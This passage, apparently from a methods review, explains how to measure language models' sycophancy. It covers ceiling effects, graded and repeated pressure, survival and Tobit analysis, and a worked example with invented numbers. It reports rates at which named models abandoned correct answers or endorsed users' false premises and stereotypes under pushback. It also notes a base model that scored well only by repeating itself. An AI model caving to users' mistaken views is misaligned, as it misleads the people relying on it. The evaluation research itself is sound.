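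The broad ranking of assistants holds up better. When the assistant initially opposed the user, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 gave way 6% to 27% of the time, whichever model played the user. Llama 4 Maverick gave way every time when Opus played the user and 83% of the time when Haiku did. All of these assistants started on the opposite side from the user, so unequal room to move can't explain such large differences. Differences in how strong their initial opinions were still could, because the judge's verdict doesn't measure strength of opinion.

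Small differences between assistants are less reliable. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations a second time with identical settings, the verdict was the same in only 79% of them. Some assistants classed as neutral or opposed after a single conversation would probably have been classed differently after a second.

Headroom also explains why assistants moved to the user's side during the conversation more often when the user asked for an opinion (51.0% of conversations) than when the user argued (36.3%), even though argument produced more sycophancy overall. Nogueira and colleagues point out that assistants facing an argument often conceded in their first reply, which left little room to drift. About 41% of first replies already took the user's side when the user argued, compared with 22% when the user asked for an opinion. Among the remaining conversations, about 62% moved to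 the user's side under argument and 65% when the user asked for an opinion, so nearly all of the difference in drift came from where the assistants stood after the first reply.

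## Designs that can tell a disposition from a ceiling

Many evaluators notice a ceiling only after scoring, when the data may lack what they need to correct for it. They can plan for a ceiling by following eight steps.

1. *State the question.* To learn how many failures customers will meet, an evaluator can compare raw scores on questions and objections like theirs. Comparing susceptibility at equal firmness takes the remaining steps.
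2. *Choose questions on which the models' baselines are spread out and overlap*, because a direct comparison is possible only at levels of firmness that both models reach. Huang and Zhang asked whether a number would pass a threshold after several rounds of arithmetic, and set the thresholds from the spread of each model's own answers, which gave each model some close calls.
3. *Push in both directions.* A ceiling hides movement one way only. Yao and colleagues use each sentence that names an option twice per question, once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. Pushing both ways also exposes stubbornness. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early study of challenged answers, points out that a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.
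4. *Run a control without the pressure*, to find out which answers would have changed anyway.
5. *Sample each question repeatedly in every condition*, because a single answer can't distinguish a 60% preference from a 99% one.
6. *Sort questions by baseline on one set of answers and measure change on another.* Luck in the sorting then can't pass for a reaction to pressure.
7. *Compare models within groups of questions with similar baselines*, then average the groups with the same weights for every model.
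8. *Report the result on more than one scale*, and say so if the ranking depends on the choice.

### Raising the pressure until the model gives way

With *graded pressure*, the evaluator raises the pressure until a model abandons its answer, much as a hearing test finds the quietest sound a person can detect. The evaluator then compares how much pressure it took to change each model's answer. This largely avoids the ceiling because it measures each model near the point where it is equally likely to keep or abandon its answer, which is where the probability curve is steepest.

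Suppose the push is proportional to the strength of the pressure, so that push = susceptibility × strength. On a question with two options, the model gives way when the push exceeds its firmness:

strength needed = firmness / susceptibility

| | Firmness 2 | Firmness 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility 1 | gives way at strength 2 | gives way at strength 6 |
| Susceptibility 2 | gives way at strength 1 | gives way at strength 3 |

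A more susceptible model with firm answers can therefore need stronger pressure to change its answer (strength 3) than a less susceptible model with looser answers (strength 2). The strength needed to change an answer measures overall steadiness, so an evaluator who wants to measure susceptibility still has to compare the models on questions where their initial answers are equally firm.

The method also needs a scale of pressure strength that works for every model. De Marez and colleagues had some success using the user's stated certainty as the scale, since each of its four levels flipped more answers than the one below. Their overall ranking of manipulations also fitted most individual models well, with a median correlation of 0.93. But in Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way less often as the user became more confident, so stated certainty doesn't work as a scale for Haiku.

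Stronger wordings can also differ from weaker ones in more than strength. SycEval's four levels are a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. When the objection follows the model's answer, only the top two levels name an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added one at every level and found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the user 49.5 and 47.5 points more often at the lower two levels, but only a few points more often at the upper two. Much of the apparent response to stronger pressure on this scale may be a response to hearing a specific answer.

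### Counting rounds

Repeating the same objection avoids the problem of wording. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which does this over five turns. In its debate test, the model defends an assigned position on 100 topics while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement. The main score, Turn of Flip, is the number of turns before the model first abandons its position (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026).

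A model that never gives way scores 5, and several models came close. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97, Qwen2.5-72B 4.90 and DeepSeek-R1 4.85. Over 100 debates, o3-mini's score means it lost three turns out of 500, and its average of 0.01 reversals means it changed sides once. A lead over the next model that rests on one debate is weak evidence that the two models differ.

Even with more debates, the cap would hide differences. Suppose a model has the same chance of giving way in every round.

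| Chance of giving way per round | Average rounds held, no limit | Average with a five-round limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 4.85 |
| 2% | 49 | 4.71 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.69 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.38 |

In both the top and bottom pairs, one model is twice as likely to give way as the other. The capped score roughly halves in the bottom pair but falls by only 3% in the top pair.

Statisticians call an observation *right-censored* when they know only that the true value exceeds some limit. A conversation that reaches round five without a concession is right-censored, and averaging it in as a 5 treats the limit as the result. Medical researchers face this problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and *survival analysis* is their way of handling it. It works with the *hazard*, the chance of failing in a given round after surviving all the earlier ones. To estimate it, the evaluator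 divides the concessions in that round by the number of conversations still going when the round began. The chance of surviving through round t is then:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Survival analysis counts a censored conversation in every round it reached and in none after that. It therefore uses all the data, but it can't show what would have happened after the last round unless the analyst assumes something about later hazards.

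Longer tests show that this assumption is risky. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to play a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which each model ended up endorsing the user's false premise or stereotype.

| Test and model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
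| False premises, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have shown no difference between Gemini and DeepSeek. But of the conversations still going after turn 5, Gemini lost 42 of 49 by turn 10 and DeepSeek lost 26 of 50, hazards of about 32% and 14% per turn. By turn 25 both models were close to the maximum and the gap had narrowed again. On stereotypes, a five-turn test would have shown a clear difference between Sonnet 5 and Terra that had almost disappeared by turn 25.

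These figures measure steadiness against a determined opponent better than susceptibility. The simulated user adapts each challenge to the model's last reply, so ten turns don't put the same pressure on every model. Some of the failures on false premises involved no pressure. Gemini missed the false premise in its first reply in 6 conversations and DeepSeek in 8, and Tang and colleagues count these as collapses at turn 1. Leaving them out changes the rates at turn 10 only slightly, to 93% for Gemini and 74% for DeepSeek.

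Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to nine models that faced up to eight challenges per question. They compared the *Cox model*, which assumes that a variable multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every round, with *accelerated failure time* models, which assume that it stretches or shrinks the time to failure. Their data violated the Cox assumption for measures of how abruptly the user's messages changed, and the accelerated failure time models had roughly half the prediction error.

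Tang and colleagues' stereotype results don't fit a constant factor either. Terra's hazard was zero up to turn 5, but it then lost 20 of its 100 remaining conversations, while Sonnet 5 lost 12 of 91. A single number comparing the two models would hide this, so an evaluator should plot the whole survival curves. The hazard can also fall even if every objection pushes equally hard, because models give up their most weakly held answers first and the answers that remain are firmer on average.

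### Models for scores stuck at the limit

The *Tobit model* treats test scores as censored. It assumes that each person has a true score with no upper limit, and that the test records the ceiling whenever the true score is at or above it. A score below the ceiling counts as an exact value, while a score at the ceiling counts only as evidence that the true value is at least that high. The analyst then looks for the averages and spreads that make the data most probable. *Robustness of statistical methods* distinguishes censoring from truncation, in which the high values are missing from the data.

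*Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) tested the method on simulated people whose scores rose by an average of 5.0 points over five occasions, with no relation between starting score and gain. It then capped the scores so that 43% were at the ceiling on the last occasion. An ordinary analysis estimated the gain at 4.16 and the correlation between starting score and gain at −0.60. The Tobit version estimated the gain at 5.00 and the correlation at 0.03. Deleting everyone who reached the ceiling, or treating their capped scores as missing, left the estimates biased.

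They also reanalysed a memory test in which 608 adults tried to recall the same 12 words four times. By the fourth attempt, 44% of the youngest group had a perfect score, compared with 16% of the oldest.

| Age | Gain, ordinary analysis | Gain, Tobit |
|---|---|---|
| 19–39 | 3.57 | 4.30 |
| 40–59 | 3.87 | 4.25 |
| 60–97 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

The youngest group goes from the smallest gain to the largest. Every difference between groups is less than twice its standard error, so neither ranking is reliable, but the ceiling clearly affected the youngest group most.

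Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, found that ignoring a ceiling when comparing two scores can produce a false change in the average. They simulated 100 people whose true average stayed the same while the spread of their scores grew by half. With 10% of first scores at the ceiling, an ordinary test wrongly found a change in 18% of simulations, and with 30% at the ceiling, it did so in 46%. The Tobit model's false-positive rate stayed near the intended 5%. Pressure can also widen the spread of AI models' scores, as the false expert did in PARROT.

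In both sets of simulations, the true scores followed the normal distribution that the Tobit model assumes. With real data, nobody can check this assumption above the ceiling, because those scores can't be observed. The method also assumes that true scores can exceed the ceiling. If an AI model would hold a position forever, its maximum score is its true score, and treating that score as censored creates a difference that doesn't exist.

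Tobit suits hard limits, such as a five-point rating or a log-odds estimate that can't exceed 3.7 because it comes from 20 samples. It doesn't correct for compression near a limit. Model A in the opening example fell from 98.2% to 88.1%, and a Tobit analysis would adjust neither score because neither is at 100%. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of medical questionnaires, recommends using a test without floors or ceilings where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

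### Giving every model the same push

An *equal-susceptibility simulation* estimates how large a difference the scale's compression would create between models that were equally susceptible. The evaluator takes each model's observed baseline log-odds on every question and subtracts the same amount from all of them to simulate equal pressure. The simulated answers go through the same sampling, filtering and scoring as the real ones. Repeating this many times gives a range of differences that equally susceptible models could produce, and a real difference outside that range needs another explanation.

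Ok and colleagues' shuffling test applies the same logic to the cap on flips, and De Marez and colleagues' simulation applies it to averages. Keeping each question's own baseline matters because the share of answers near the threshold largely determines how many will flip.

The simulation is only as reliable as its inputs. If a model got 20 right answers out of 20, its firmness could be 4 or 8, so the evaluator should try both. Evaluators who suspect that one model is simply sharper than another can repeat the simulation with a push proportional to each model's spread. If the observed difference falls inside the simulated range, the scale alone is enough to explain it, but the models may still differ in disposition.

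### Showing that two models don't differ

A small or noisy test will usually miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that two models are equally susceptible. Huang and Zhang call such results unresolved. Gupta and colleagues support their claims of no effect with a Bayes factor or an *equivalence test*.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points either way. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences of +3 or more and of −3 or less. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. If two models differ by 1 point with a standard error of 3, the interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9, and the data support neither a difference nor equivalence. With a standard error of 1, it runs from −0.6 to 2.6, and the models are equivalent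 within the chosen limit.

Models near a ceiling can pass an equivalence test too easily if its limit is set in percentage points. Suppose two models both have a firmness of 7, and pressure pushes them down by 1 and 3 in log-odds. Their scores fall by 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. With enough questions, they would pass as equivalent within 3 points, although one moved three times as far as the other. The evaluator should either set the limit in log-odds or use questions on which a difference could show.

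### Two models from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model U or model V is more susceptible to a user's opinion. Both models answer the same 1,000 two-option questions in four runs, answering each question 20 times per run. The evaluator uses the first run to sort the questions and the second as the control. The user endorses the wrong answer in the third run and the right answer in the fourth. All the numbers are invented.

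| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 95.7% | 77.5% |
| User endorses the wrong answer | 86.8% (−8.9) | 63.8% (−13.7) |
| User endorses the right answer | 98.9% (+3.2) | 87.7% (+10.2) |

V moves further in both directions, so it would rank as more susceptible than U by raw change. Dividing each fall by the control score gives the same order (0.09 for U and 0.18 for V).

The evaluator then runs the equal-susceptibility simulation with several pushes toward the wrong answer.

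| Push given to both models | U's fall | V's fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 13.7 points |
| 1.5 | 5.7 points | 21.3 points |
| 2 | 8.9 points | 28.9 points |
| Observed | 8.9 points | 13.7 points |

With a shared push of 1.5, the scale alone would make V fall over 15 points further than U. The actual gap is only 4.8 points, and random variation in the answers would typically change it by about 0.4. U's fall requires a push of 2 and V's a push of 1, so no shared push can explain both. This suggests that U is more susceptible.

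Comparing questions with similar baselines tests this without assuming that the push is the same at every level. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the sorting run divides the questions cleanly into four groups. In the table, a negative value means the model preferred the wrong answer from the start.

| Log-odds of the right answer | Control score | Questions, U | Questions, V | U, wrong opinion | V, wrong opinion |
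|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 25 | 140 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50 | 400 | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 125 | 300 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 800 | 160 | 95.3% | 98.2% |

In every group, the two models start at the same level and U finishes lower, so U fell further on any order-preserving scale. V looked worse overall because most of its questions are in the groups where a push causes a large drop, while 80% of U's are in the top group. If each model had the combined question mix of both, U would fall by 18.9 points and V by 8.5.

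On questions where the models started at 26.9%, a correct opinion from the user raised U to 73.1% and V to 50.0%. U therefore follows the user more readily than V does, whether the user is right or wrong.

U's questions at 73.1% may be harder than V's, so the evaluator looks at the 180 questions on which both models fall in the same group. Suppose the average push on those questions is 1.9 for U and 1.1 for V. That would rule out different questions as the main cause of the gap. U's push could also be larger because its log-odds are more spread out in general, but they vary less across questions than V's (standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.84). Dividing each model's push by its standard deviation gives 1.5 for U and 0.5 for V, so U's is still larger.

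Finally, U might react to any added sentence. The evaluator decides beforehand that a change of less than 5 points wouldn't matter, then adds a neutral sentence to the 50 questions on which U starts at 73.1%. The score falls by 0.8 points with a standard error of 2, so the 90% interval runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 2.5. Both ends are less than 5 points from zero, so the neutral sentence has no effect that matters here and can't explain a fall of 46 points.

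In these data, V loses more right answers than U when users voice a wrong opinion, about 137 per thousand against 89. But the data also support the conclusion that U is more susceptible, at least to the sentence tested. Graded pressure, such as repeating the opinion, could test this further. If the effects of repetition add up, U should abandon its firmest answers at the third repetition and V at the sixth, so a test that stopped after five would miss V's concessions on those answers.

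### When no analysis helps

Suppose the evaluator had only the 800 questions at 99.3% for U and only the questions at 73.1% or below for V. The simulation would still run and regression software would still print an adjusted difference, but both would rest on a guess about how U would react to questions it finds hard, and the evaluator could replace that guess only by asking new questions. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the five models had only one correct answer in common on clock reading, and the paper lists two of Mistral Small 4's results on clocks as impossible to estimate.

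If a model never moves and all its answers are near 100%, it may have low susceptibility or very high firmness, and no calculation can separate the two. Claude Opus 5 is a more informative case because it didn't move at any level of certainty in Huang and Zhang's moral stories, even on those where its own verdicts were divided. A small push should have changed some of those verdicts, so this is good evidence that Opus 5 has low susceptibility to the particular lines used. Ranking it against another model that didn't move either would require stronger pressure.

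The evaluator should also read the replies. The base version of Olmo 3 7B collapsed in only 8% of Tang and colleagues' stereotype conversations, fewer than any of the commercial models. It often repeated the same reply whatever the user wrote, and the scoring counted each repetition as holding firm.
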